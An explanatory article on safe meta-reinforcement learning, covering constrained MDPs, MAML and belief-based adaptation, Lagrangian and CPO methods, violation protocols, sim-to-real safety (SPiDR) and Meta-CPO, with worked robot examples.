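# Safe meta-reinforcement learning: adapting quickly to new tasks under cost constraints

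## What is safe meta-reinforcement learning?

Safe meta-reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning about agents that must learn new tasks quickly without doing damage as they learn. The agent first trains on many related tasks, then uses what it learned to master another one from little experience while keeping some measured cost, such as collisions or excess speed, within a limit. The field combines the fast adaptation of meta-reinforcement learning with the cost limits of safe reinforcement learning. Most meta-reinforcement learning methods optimize only reward, and most safe reinforcement learning methods are designed for a single task that stays the same.

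In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities over actions. The agent learns by trial and error, changing its policy to increase the total reward. Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019) noted in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* that conventional methods learn a separate policy for every task and often need millions of interactions for each.

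Engineers can train a walking robot in a simulator, where falls do no damage and the floor can have any friction they choose. But the robot will work on a real floor whose friction nobody has measured. A gait tuned to rubber matting may fail on wet tile, and learning a new gait from scratch on the tile would mean many falls. So the engineers train the robot on thousands of simulated floors with different friction. They hope it will learn to estimate a new floor's friction from a few steps and adjust its gait, all without falling. Friction is a realistic unknown. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives the example of robot-hand training, where researchers often draw surface friction or joint damping at random from a bounded interval.

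### The constrained problem and the family of tasks

The standard model of one such task is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r, a cost function c and a cost limit d. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

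maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

Here R(π) is the expected value of Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), the discounted sum of rewards over time steps t, and C(π) is the expected value of Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ), the same sum for costs. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. A policy is feasible if C(π) ≤ d. Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 when it falls and 0 otherwise, and a fall ends the episode. If we ignore the discount, C(π) is the probability of a fall in each episode, and d = 0.02 allows at most one fall per fifty episodes on average.

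Some papers write the constraint differently. Ni and Kamgarpour, for instance, require a value to stay at or above zero, which is the same condition with the sign reversed and the limit included in the value. For a small CMDP with known transition probabilities, linear programming can compute the best policy directly. A robot on an unknown floor has a large state space and unknown transition probabilities, so it has to learn from samples.

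Meta-reinforcement learning replaces the single task with a probability distribution over a family of tasks. Each task may have its own dynamics, reward and cost. The tasks usually share the same set of possible observations, a convention that *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) also follows. During meta-training, the agent adapts to one sampled task after another, and the training procedure revises the shared starting knowledge according to how well the agent performs after adapting. The resulting policy is called the meta-policy. At meta-test, the agent faces tasks held out from training. The shared knowledge no longer changes, and the agent's score is its performance after a small amount of experience on the new task.

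The phases differ in what the agent can observe and in how much harm a mistake can do. Ni and Kamgarpour assume a simulator that the algorithm can query at any state and action, so it can place the robot mid-stride on ice, push the left leg, and observe the result. On a real floor, it can only run a policy from a starting position and record what follows. Violations are usually harmless in the simulator but may do a great deal of harm outside it.

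### Ways of adapting to a new task

One approach is to learn a good starting point for ordinary gradient-based learning. The best-known method is MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. Let θ be the weights of the policy network and Lᵢ the loss on task i, which is the negative expected reward. In the inner loop, the agent runs the current policy on task i for a few episodes and takes a gradient step, θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ). In the outer loop, it runs the adapted policies and moves the starting point to reduce the losses after adaptation, θ ← θ − β∇Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′). The outer loop differentiates with respect to θ through the inner update, which requires second derivatives. The starting policy can walk poorly on every floor, as long as it is within a gradient step or so of policies that walk well.

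Another approach keeps the weights fixed at meta-test and infers which task the agent is facing. The agent records what it has seen and done on the task so far, called the context, and uses this to form a belief, which is a set of probabilities over the possible tasks. In PEARL (Rakelly et al.), a network maps the context to a probability distribution over a short vector z that represents the task. The agent draws one z, acts for a whole episode as if that z were correct, adds the episode to the context, and draws again from the narrowed distribution.

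*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) gives the policy the whole belief about the task at every step, instead of one guess per episode, so the agent can behave differently when it is unsure. In an illustrative example, the agent has to find a hidden goal on a grid. An agent that sampled one guess at a time revisited squares it had already searched and needed six episodes to match an agent that knew where the goal was. The VariBAD agent searched systematically and matched it from the third episode. The ideal search strategy, which can be computed on so small a grid, matched it from the second.

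In-context reinforcement learning drops the explicit belief. A network with fixed weights, often a transformer, takes its own history on the task as input and outputs the next action. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to two papers from 2016 and the name to Laskin and colleagues in 2023. Laskin's group trained a network to imitate other algorithms over their entire course of learning, so that it copied how they improved. The defining feature of the approach is that performance rises as the context grows, although the weights don't change. A common hypothesis is that the network runs some learning algorithm of its own as it processes the history. For the early systems, Moeini and colleagues mention a simpler possibility, that the network may just identify the most similar training task and act as if it were in that task.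 That would explain why those systems did well only on tasks close to the ones they had trained on. It also makes the approach harder to distinguish from belief-based methods.

### Keeping to a cost limit on one task

None of this involves a cost. A simple way to include one is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost, but the right penalty is hard to choose. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried fixed penalties in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, using a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost for leaving a narrower safe zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot incurred very high costs, while with a coefficient of 5 it avoided costs but never learned to earn any reward.

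Lagrangian methods learn the penalty coefficient during training. The policy maximises R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. After each policy update, the algorithm sets λ ← max(0, λ + α(C(π) − d)), so λ rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. Under suitable assumptions this converges to the best feasible policy, but the cost can oscillate around the limit before then. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed that the rule amounts to integral control, because λ is a running total of past violations. It keeps rising as long as the cost exceeds the limit, even if the cost is already falling, and it stays high for a while afterwards, which causes the oscillation. They damped the oscillation by adding a term for the current excess and a term for how fast the cost is changing,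 and violations during training dropped sharply.

Achiam and colleagues took a different route with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to keep every intermediate policy near the limit. At each update CPO replaces the true problem with a simpler one that holds near the current weights θₖ:

- maximise gᵀ(θ − θₖ), the predicted gain in reward;
- subject to C(πₖ) − d + bᵀ(θ − θₖ) ≤ 0, a straight-line approximation of the cost constraint;
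- and ½(θ − θₖ)ᵀH(θ − θₖ) ≤ δ, which keeps the new policy close to the old one.

Here g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, and H measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the policy's behaviour. The last condition defines the trust region, the neighbourhood in which the approximations are reasonably accurate. If no point in this region meets the cost constraint, CPO ignores reward for that step and only lowers cost.

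CPO guarantees that after an update the expected cost is at most d + √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest average amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected cost. This bound is loose, since with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 it allows the cost to exceed the limit by about 1,400 times ε. CPO did much better than this in practice. On the simpler test tasks it tracked the limit almost exactly, while the Lagrangian method it was compared with did not reliably keep to the limit during training. On the four-legged robot, the Lagrangian method seemed to work until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. However, Stooke and colleagues cite a later comparison on the Safety Gym benchmark in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better.

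Constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO; Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) uses neither a Lagrange multiplier nor a constrained subproblem. At each iteration, it estimates the current policy's expected cost. If the estimate is at most d + η, where η is a small tolerance, the algorithm takes an ordinary step to raise reward. Otherwise, it takes one to lower cost. The switch is immediate, whereas a Lagrange multiplier can keep penalising a policy that already meets the constraint.

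Xu and colleagues proved that CRPO's shortfall in reward and its constraint violation both shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of updates. With function approximation, the best comparable result for Lagrangian methods had the violation shrinking only as 1/T^¼, so halving it would take sixteen times as many updates instead of four. CRPO's guarantee applies to the policy it returns at the end, which it picks at random from the iterates that passed the cost check. The policies it ran during training may have broken the limit, and the starting policy does not need to be feasible.

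### Expected cost and state-wise constraints

So far "safe" has meant that the average cost is low enough. Suppose a delivery robot crashes in 1 out of 100 episodes, with a cost of 1 per crash and a limit of 0.02. Its expected cost is 0.01, half the limit, so its policy is feasible even though the robot still crashes. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the CMDP constraint bounds an expectation and gives no guarantee for any individual trajectory.

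A state-wise constraint rules out the crash. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires h(xₜ) ≤ 0 at every time step t, where h is a function that is positive exactly in the unsafe states. The delivery robot violates this constraint when it crashes, even though its other ninety-nine episodes are clean. Many practical limits have this form, such as the limits on joint torque, distance to an obstacle and drug dose listed in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025). State-wise constraints are much harder to meet, because the policy has to stay inside the safe region however the random events turn out.

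The chance constraint, which caps the probability of a bad episode, lies between the two. The delivery robot would satisfy a cap of 5 per cent but fail one of 0.5 per cent. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an expected-cost limit implies a chance constraint if the cost function is chosen suitably, but that the two are not equivalent. For example, if each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1 and the expected number of unsafe steps is at most 0.05, the probability of any unsafe step is also at most 0.05. The converse fails because a robot that rarely enters the unsafe zone but stays there for a thousand steps can meet the cap on probability and far exceed the limit on expected cost.

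A constraint that applies "at every time step" may still only limit an average. One of the problems in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) limits the expected cost at each step separately. This prevents a policy from using its whole budget in one step, but the expected cost is an average over episodes, so occasional crashes are still possible. An absolute guarantee is often impossible when the task is unknown. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, require the state constraints to hold at all times "with high probability" over the possible tasks. They also observe that most work on safe meta-reinforcement learning uses the CMDP and its expected costs, so a report that an agent was safe usually means that it was safe on average.

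### Why it is hard to combine the two

An agent adapts by trying actions on the new task, and violations happen during these trials. In MAML, every inner gradient step needs fresh episodes from the current policy, and the first batch comes from a starting policy that has no information about the floor under the robot. The outer loop does not make that starting policy safe, because it scores only the policies that come after the update. With PEARL, a robot that first guesses dry rubber when the floor is wet tile will walk for a whole episode as if on rubber. VariBAD explores more cleverly, but only to increase reward. An agent that learns in context starts with an empty context, and if it has copied complete learning histories, it may also have copied the clumsy early behavior in them.

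The single-task safety methods are not enough on their own, because they all correct the policy using costs measured on the current task. A Lagrange multiplier rises once the agent exceeds the cost limit, and CRPO switches to reducing cost when its cost estimate is already too high. CPO predicts costs in advance, but it does so from cost estimates based on episodes on the same floor, and its guarantee of staying near the limit assumes that it starts from a feasible policy. A policy that was feasible on the training floors may not be feasible on a new one. Cho and Sun (2023), in *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming*, say they use meta-learning because policies trained on fixed tasks are likely to violate the constraints when the task changes.

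Small samples make the problem worse. Suppose the walking robot's gait leads to a fall in 1 episode out of 20 on the new floor, when the limit is 1 in 50. There is a 60 per cent chance that the robot does not fall in ten trial episodes, which would make the gait look safe. More trials would reveal the risk but cause more falls. A very cautious shuffle avoids falls, but the robot may learn little from it about how much grip it has.

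Fast adaptation can also improve safety. Ni and Kamgarpour argue that reducing real-world interactions matters even more under constraints, because any interaction may violate one. An agent that needs ten episodes to find a good gait has fewer chances to fall than one that needs ten thousand, provided the policies it runs in those ten are not especially risky.

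## When are constraint violations allowed?

An agent that learns by trial and error will sometimes exceed its cost limit, and researchers disagree about which of these violations count. Some count every violation on the new task, while others judge only the policy the agent has after adapting. Under the second standard, a robot that fell repeatedly while adapting may still be described as safe.

### Four protocols

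Ni and Kamgarpour let their agent violate constraints freely during meta-training, because it trains in a simulator. On the real-world test task, every policy it runs, including the first, must be feasible. They call this safe exploration. Xu and Zhu (2025) set the same requirement in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* and call it anytime safety.

A weaker protocol requires only the final adapted policy to be feasible. Meta-CPO, Cho and Sun's extension of constrained policy optimisation to many tasks, follows this protocol. Ni and Kamgarpour point out that its guarantee does not cover the policies the agent runs during adaptation.

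Another protocol tolerates violations on each task as long as they shrink on average. Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *A CMDP-within-Online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that meets tasks one after another. On task t it takes M learning steps and returns a policy π̂ₜ. After T tasks, the average violation is

(1/T) Σₜ [Cₜ(π̂ₜ) − dₜ],

where Cₜ and dₜ are the expected cost and the cost limit on task t. This measure is lenient in two ways. It leaves out the policies that the agent tried before it arrived at π̂ₜ, and it lets a cautious policy on one task make up for a dangerous one on another.

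The strictest protocol forbids violations at any time, including during meta-training. It suits physical machines, such as mobile robots, that have no simulator to train in. *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* (2025) addresses this case with policy masking, which changes the learned policy to make unsafe actions very unlikely, but not impossible. The experiments used four standard simulated tasks (Frozen Lake, Acrobot, Half Cheetah and Hopper), so they are not direct evidence about physical machines.

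| Protocol | During meta-training | While adapting to a new task | After adapting | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe on the test task | Violations allowed in simulation | Every policy feasible | Feasible | Ni and Kamgarpour |
| Shrinking on average | No separate phase | Violations allowed | Average violation must shrink | Khattar and colleagues |
| Safe once adapted | Violations allowed | Violations allowed | Feasible | Meta-CPO |
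| Safe at all times | No violations | No violations | No violations | Policy masking |

Suppose the walking robot may fall in at most 2 per cent of episodes. On a new floor it runs three policies in turn, which fall in 10, 4 and 1 per cent of episodes. The robot meets the limit if only the adapted policy counts, but it fails anytime safety. Now suppose that on a second floor its final policy falls in 2.5 per cent of episodes. The final policies average 1.75 per cent over the two floors, so the measure that Khattar and colleagues use shows no violation, although the robot exceeds the limit on the second floor.

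### Why the first action is the hard case

Anytime safety is hardest to achieve at the start, because the agent has no data from the new task and its first policy must be feasible on every task it might face. After a few episodes, the agent can rule out some of these tasks and choose a policy that is feasible on the rest.

It can be impossible to guarantee zero cost while adapting to a new task. Suppose there are two tasks, each consisting of a single decision. In task A, going left costs 1 and going right costs nothing. In task B, the costs are reversed. An agent that knows its task can avoid all cost. An agent that doesn't know could identify the task from the cost of a single move, but it has to make that move before it knows which direction is safe.

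If the agent goes left with probability p, its expected cost is p in task A and 1 − p in task B. These costs add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more. If the cost limit is below 0.5, no policy is feasible on both tasks.

Knowing that one task is more common doesn't help. If nine tasks out of ten are of type A, an agent that always goes right has an average cost of 0.1 across tasks, which would satisfy a limit of 0.2 on the average. But it incurs a cost of 1 on every task of type B. Xu and Zhu therefore require their meta-policy to meet the constraint on every task in the distribution.

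Adding a third action, waiting, which has zero cost in both tasks, guarantees a feasible first policy for any limit, because the agent can always wait. The agent can also use the allowed cost to identify the task. With a limit of 0.1, it can go left with probability 0.1, go right with probability 0.1 and otherwise wait. Its expected cost is exactly 0.1 in both tasks, and it takes five episodes on average to make its first move, which reveals the task.

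### The simultaneous Slater condition

Ni and Kamgarpour assume that a shared safe policy exists. They call this assumption the simultaneous Slater condition. It requires a single policy π and a safety margin ξ > 0 such that

Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ − ξ for every task i in the family.

The ordinary Slater condition, a common assumption in constrained optimisation, is weaker. It requires each task to have some policy with a safety margin, but the policy can differ between tasks. Without the waiting action, tasks A and B still meet the ordinary condition for any positive limit, but they meet the simultaneous condition only if the limit is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, choosing at random is feasible on both tasks but leaves no margin.

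The margin is necessary because the agent trains on a finite number of tasks, all slightly different from the test task. Let ε be the largest difference between the test task and the nearest training task in reward, cost, starting states or transition probabilities. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, a policy with margin ξ on the training tasks has a margin of at least ξ − εL on the test task, where L = 1/(1 − γ) + 2γ/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.9, L is 190, so a difference of only 0.001 could reduce the margin by 0.19, when the total discounted cost can reach 10. This is a worst case, but it shows why a policy that only just meets the limit in training is a poor choice for the first episode.

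Researchers who study safe exploration on a single task with unknown dynamics make similar assumptions. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes a policy that stays below the limit by a fixed margin under all plausible dynamics, arguing that nobody could certify a policy as safe without prior knowledge. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a cautious policy that meets the constraint under every plausible model. Their agent switches to this policy whenever the cost so far, plus a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come, would reach the limit. The cautious policy can come from a simulator or existing data, but in safe meta-reinforcement learning it usually has to come from meta-training.

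The simultaneous condition is most plausible when tasks differ mainly in difficulty. Ni and Kamgarpour tested their algorithm on a 7 × 7 grid with unsafe cells, where random moves sometimes replace the agent's chosen ones. The tasks differ only in how often this happens, which is the noise level. Any policy that is feasible at the highest noise level is also feasible at the lower ones, so they found a shared safe policy by solving the noisiest task. At high noise, the best route is a long detour along the edge of the grid instead of the shortcut between the unsafe cells. Tasks that differ in floor friction may work similarly, if a slow shuffle that is safe on ice is also safe on rubber.

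The condition is less plausible when the safe action in one task is dangerous in another, as with tasks A and B. A driver who does not know whether traffic keeps left or right cannot pick a side that is safe everywhere. Ni and Kamgarpour say that in autonomous driving the condition holds if some policy avoids all collisions in every task. A parked car can meet this condition by staying parked, but a car already on a motorway cannot wait as safely. Wendl and colleagues similarly object that MASE, an earlier method for safe exploration, relies on an emergency stop that can in effect halt time in any state. A slow delivery robot may have something close to such a stop, but a legged robot in mid-stride does not.

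Engineers can make the condition easier to satisfy by training on a narrower range of tasks, but the real task may then fall outside that range.

### Are violations in simulation free?

A fall in a simulator does no damage, but the agent learns the cost of each action from the simulator. If the simulator is inaccurate, the agent may exceed its cost limit on the real task.

The usual precaution is domain randomisation. Engineers train the agent in many versions of the simulator, with different masses, frictions or motor strengths, and require its average cost over all of them to stay within the limit. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can fail even when every simulator is almost exactly right. In its example, the agent makes one choice and then ends up either in a state that yields a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, or in one that yields neither. With a simulator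 error of 0.01, the riskier action leads to the costly state with probability 0.51 in every simulator but 0.52 in reality, and the safer action with probability 0.50 in every simulator but 0.51 in reality. The cost limit corresponds to a probability of 0.51, so the riskier action, which earns more reward, meets the limit in every simulator but exceeds it in reality.

In simulation, the riskier action earns more reward and just meets the limit, so the agent chooses it. In reality, that action exceeds the limit by only about 2 per cent, while the safer action would have stayed within it. Randomisation cannot remove the excess because all the simulators have the same error.

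SPiDR adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulators' predictions vary. At each training step, the algorithm takes the current state and action and runs them through several randomly chosen versions of the simulator. It computes the variance of the predicted next states, v(s, a), and trains the agent on the cost

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ v(s, a),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent thus learns to avoid situations in which small physical differences lead to very different outcomes, such as a stumble. The rest of the training stays the same, and engineers can use any standard algorithm for CMDPs.

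The safety proof bounds the real cost by the average simulated cost plus a term proportional to the distance between the simulated and real distributions of next states. If the penalty is at least as large as that term, any policy that meets the limit in the penalised simulation also meets it in reality. Measuring the distance requires real data, so SPiDR uses the variance of the simulators' predictions instead. As and colleagues justify this by assuming that reality is close to the average of the simulators and that the predictions always have some spread. They note that if the predictions collapse to a single point, the variance underestimates any error. SPiDR therefore adds no penalty when all the simulators predict the same wrong outcome.

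As and colleagues trained SPiDR policies only in simulation, then tested them on two real machines. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena. A four-legged Unitree Go1 robot had to follow commands to move and turn while keeping its joints away from the ends of their range. They ran each policy five times on the car or ten times on the Go1. SPiDR stayed within the cost limit on both machines. Ordinary domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both machines.

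The extra caution did not reduce reward much. On the Go1 the two methods performed about equally well, and on the car SPiDR did better, because the policies from ordinary domain randomisation drove faster and often overshot the goal. As and colleagues also tried RAMU, an earlier method designed to withstand errors in the simulator. On the Go1, RAMU followed the commands in only 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. But RAMU had trained in only one version of the simulator, which As and colleagues consider the main reason for its failure, so the result may not be strong evidence about other robust methods.

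Simpler remedies did not work on the car. Lowering the cost limit during training reduced the real cost, but not enough, even with a training limit of zero. A lower limit also requires the same extra caution in every state, including those the simulator models well. In a simulated version of the car task, As and colleagues widened the range of throttle settings used in training from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policies still violated the constraint under the more realistic test dynamics.

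SPiDR aims for zero-shot safety, which means that the first policy run on the real machine already satisfies the constraints. As and colleagues first find a range of λ values that make the penalty about as large as the cost. They try the largest value on the real machine, then reduce it until the measured cost is close to the limit. The first run therefore needs no real data, but it is safe only if the initial λ is large enough. Engineers have to judge this from how accurate they believe the simulator is. The later, less cautious policies depend on real trials.

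SPiDR's policy does not adapt on the real machine, but it could be the starting point for an agent that does. Ni and Kamgarpour mention SPiDR as one way to compute the shared safe policy that their algorithm runs first. Wendl and colleagues, who include several of SPiDR's developers, use simulator-trained policies as the fallback for an agent that keeps learning on real hardware.

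## How is a constraint built into gradient-based meta-learning?

The simplest way to make MAML account for costs is to change only the reward. At each step the agent receives r(s, a) − w·c(s, a), where w is a fixed penalty weight, and the inner and outer loops run as before. This takes almost no extra code, and Xu and Zhu still used "MAML with penalty" as a baseline in 2025. The drawback is that every task uses the same w.

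### One penalty weight for many tasks

Suppose a delivery robot chooses a speed v and incurs a cost of v², with a cost limit of 1. The value of the parcels varies, so the reward is 2v on one task and 6v on another. The best feasible speed is 1 on every task, but with a penalty weight of w, the penalised reward is highest at v = 1/w on the first task and v = 3/w on the second.

A weight of 1 is right for the cheap parcels, but it makes the robot drive at speed 3 with the valuable ones and incur nine times the allowed cost. If the weight is raised to 3, which is right for the valuable parcels, the robot drives at a third of the allowed speed with the cheap ones and earns a third of the possible reward. A weight of 2 is wrong on both tasks. The correct weight is the extra reward per unit of cost that a slightly higher cost limit would bring, and this differs between tasks even when they have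 the same limit.

Further adaptation doesn't help, because the inner loop follows the gradient of the penalised reward. With w = 1 and valuable parcels, each gradient step takes the robot closer to speed 3.

Experiments on single tasks show the same pattern. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) reports that simulated robots that can earn more reward need a larger penalty weight to meet their constraints. A weight large enough for the end of training may be too large at the start, when the agent earns little, so that it learns only to avoid cost. In *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023), no weight worked well on all five control tasks tested. Weights of 0.1 or less often led to more reward and more violations, while weights of 1, 10 and 100 usually led to fewer violations and less reward.

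Sometimes no fixed penalty weight works even on one task. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, gives an example in which a loss f falls along the quarter circle f = √(1 − g²) as a constrained quantity g rises towards 1, and g has a small limit ε. If the weight on g is below 1, the penalised loss is lowest at g = 1, far over the limit. If the weight is above 1, the penalised loss is lowest at g = 0, which leaves the whole allowance unused. No weight leads to g = ε. The four-legged robot in Achiam and colleagues' penalty experiments may have had a similar problem, though a weight between 1 and 5 might have worked.

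Another option is to penalise only the excess over the limit, so that feasible policies incur no penalty. *CSPO* (2026) points out that a smooth version of this penalty, such as the squared excess, generally gives the exact constrained solution only as the penalty weight goes to infinity. The squared excess is almost flat near the limit, so a tiny violation adds very little penalty and still earns some reward. Very large weights make the gradients noisier and can make the policy too cautious.

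### Constrained steps in both loops

Cho and Sun's Meta-CPO (AAAI 2024) uses CPO in both the inner and outer loops and has no fixed weight. Cho and Sun believed it was the first framework of its kind.

On each sampled task, the agent starts from the meta-policy's weights, φ₀ = θ, and takes K steps. Before each step, it runs the current policy for several episodes to estimate the reward gradient g, the cost gradient b and the expected cost C(φₖ). It then applies the usual CPO update, which sets φₖ₊₁ to the φ that maximises gᵀ(φ − φₖ) subject to C(φₖ) − d + bᵀ(φ − φₖ) ≤ 0 and ½(φ − φₖ)ᵀH(φ − φₖ) ≤ δ. If no φ meets both conditions, the agent only lowers cost, as in ordinary CPO, and may still exceed the cost limit d after the step.

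The cost constraint in this problem is a straight-line approximation, so a step that satisfies it can still break the real limit. Suppose the delivery robot is moving at speed 0.5, where its cost is 0.25 and rises at a rate of 1 per unit of speed. The straight line predicts that the cost will reach the limit of 1 at speed 1.25, but the actual cost at that speed is 1.56. Meta-CPO therefore follows each step with a backtracking line search, which shortens the step until the cost and the change in the policy are acceptable. Half the proposed step would take the robot to speed 0.875, where its cost is 0.77.

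The line search can be no more accurate than its cost estimates. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 10, the average over ten episodes has a standard error of about 3, which is large compared with a limit of 5. An agent that underestimates its cost by 3 may take a step towards more reward when it is already over the limit. One remedy for CPO's approximation errors is to train against a slightly inflated cost. Achiam and colleagues found that this almost completely made up for the errors in their original CPO experiments, but the right amount of inflation may vary between tasks.

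The outer loop then looks at the adapted policies. Let φᵢ(θ) be the weights that the agent reaches on task i after K steps from θ. The outer problem is

maximise F(θ) = (1/M) Σᵢ Rᵢ(φᵢ(θ)) subject to G(θ) = (1/M) Σᵢ [Cᵢ(φᵢ(θ)) − dᵢ] ≤ 0,

where M is the number of sampled tasks. Meta-CPO solves it by taking CPO steps on θ as well. Each outer step finds the new weights θ′ that

- maximise (dF/dθ)ᵀ(θ′ − θ);
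- subject to G(θ) + (dG/dθ)ᵀ(θ′ − θ) ≤ 0;
- and a trust region around θ.

The outer step has its own line search, and it also falls back on reducing cost alone when no θ′ is feasible.

G is an average over tasks, so a low cost on one task can offset an excess on another. The outer step can therefore produce weights that violate some tasks' constraints, although Cho and Sun describe it as finding weights that satisfy them all. Ni and Kamgarpour accordingly classify Meta-CPO as a method that satisfies constraints only in expectation over tasks. G also leaves out the cost of the meta-policy, which is the first policy the agent runs on a new task.

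### Differentiating through an optimisation problem

An outer step in Meta-CPO requires dF/dθ, which measures how changing the starting weights affects reward after adaptation. By the chain rule, this requires the derivative of the final weights φ_K with respect to θ, which is a product of K factors of the form dφₖ₊₁/dφₖ. In MAML, each factor is easy to write down because the inner update is an explicit formula. In Meta-CPO, φₖ₊₁ is the solution of a constrained problem, which a solver finds numerically. The gradients g and b and the cost C(φₖ) all depend on φₖ, so changing φₖ changes both the objective and the constraint of this problem.

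The derivative can be computed because the inner problem is a convex program, which means that the feasible region has no dents and any local optimum is also a global one. Under mild conditions, a set of equations and inequalities called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions characterises the solution of a convex program. Differentiating the equations shows how the solution moves when the problem changes.

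A problem with one variable shows how this works. Suppose reward alone favours a speed of p, but the speed limit is h. The robot picks the permitted speed x closest to p, which means minimising ½(x − p)² subject to x ≤ h. The KKT conditions are

- x − p + μ = 0;
- μ(x − h) = 0;
- μ ≥ 0 and x ≤ h,

where μ is the Lagrange multiplier. Differentiating the two equations gives

dx − dp + dμ = 0 and μ(dx − dh) + (x − h)dμ = 0.

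If p = 3 and h = 2, the solution is x = 2 with μ = 1. Since x − h = 0, the second equation becomes dx = dh. Raising the limit by 0.1 therefore raises the speed by 0.1, while a small change in p has no effect. If p = 1 and h = 2, the solution is x = 1 with μ = 0. The second equation then gives dμ = 0, so dx = dp. Raising p by 0.1 now raises the speed by 0.1, while a small change in the limit has no effect. At p = h the solution switches between these cases, and its derivative does not exist.

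In Meta-CPO, the unknown is the whole vector of policy weights, and the differentiated conditions form a large system of linear equations. When the cost limit restricts an inner step, the outer gradient therefore accounts for how changing the starting weights would relax or tighten that restriction.

This precision takes a lot of computation. Cho and Sun used the software library cvxpylayers, which scales poorly to large numbers of parameters. Their policy network had two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, or roughly 1,500 to 2,500 weights depending on the environment. They also replaced the matrix H with Euclidean distance, so the trust region limits how far the weights move but not how much the robot's behaviour changes. Their argument that performance never falls from one update to the next relies on the original trust region. They acknowledge that the replacement can compromise this guarantee,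 and they take several inner steps per task partly to compensate. They also report unstable performance on high-dimensional tasks and under external disturbances.

### How Meta-CPO performed

Cho and Sun tested Meta-CPO in three simulated environments built with Safety Gym. In Point-Circle, a simple robot earns reward for running in a circle but must stay within a safe region. Car-Circle-Hazard uses a car-like robot and adds hazards. In Point-Button, the robot must touch the active button while avoiding the other buttons and the hazards. Each meta-training iteration used five tasks, with five inner steps on each.

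The tasks differ in their layout, and Cho and Sun drew the test layouts from different ranges than the training layouts.

| Environment | What varies | Meta-training | Meta-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | Circle radius | 1.0–1.5 | 2.0–2.5 |
| Point-Circle | Wall distance divided by radius | 0.65–0.75 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Car-Circle-Hazard | Circle radius | 0.7–1.0 | 1.2–1.5 |
| Car-Circle-Hazard | Number of hazards | 3–7 | 7–12 |
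| Point-Button | Buttons, and likewise hazards | 3–6 | 6–10 |
| Point-Button | Size of the area where objects appear | 1.75–2.0 | 2.5–3.0 |

The training and test ranges share at most an endpoint, so the test tasks lie outside the training range. In Point-Circle, the test walls also cut off more of the circle, which sharpens the conflict between reward and cost. For Car-Circle-Hazard, Cho and Sun lowered the cost limit from 10 in training to 5 in testing.

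The baselines were trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the unconstrained method that CPO builds on, ordinary CPO, and Meta-TRPO, which meta-learns without a constraint. TRPO earned high returns but far exceeded the cost limit, and CPO was unstable at test time. Meta-CPO adapted quickly and kept its cost below the limit, even after the limit in Car-Circle-Hazard fell to 5. Cho and Sun show these results as curves averaged over three random seeds.

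This is encouraging evidence that the method can handle layouts unlike those in training. But none of the baselines both used meta-learning and accounted for cost, so the experiments don't show how much differentiating through the solver helped, or whether MAML with a well-chosen penalty would have done as well.

### C-MAML: a cheaper outer gradient

Daaboul, Kuhm and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Meta Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, avoided differentiating through the solver. Their method, constrained MAML (C-MAML), uses the approximation from first-order MAML, which treats the derivative of the adapted weights with respect to the starting weights as the identity matrix. The outer loop therefore computes a gradient at the adapted weights and applies it directly to the starting weights. If the adapted policy would do better by turning the robot earlier, the update makes the starting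 policy turn it earlier too.

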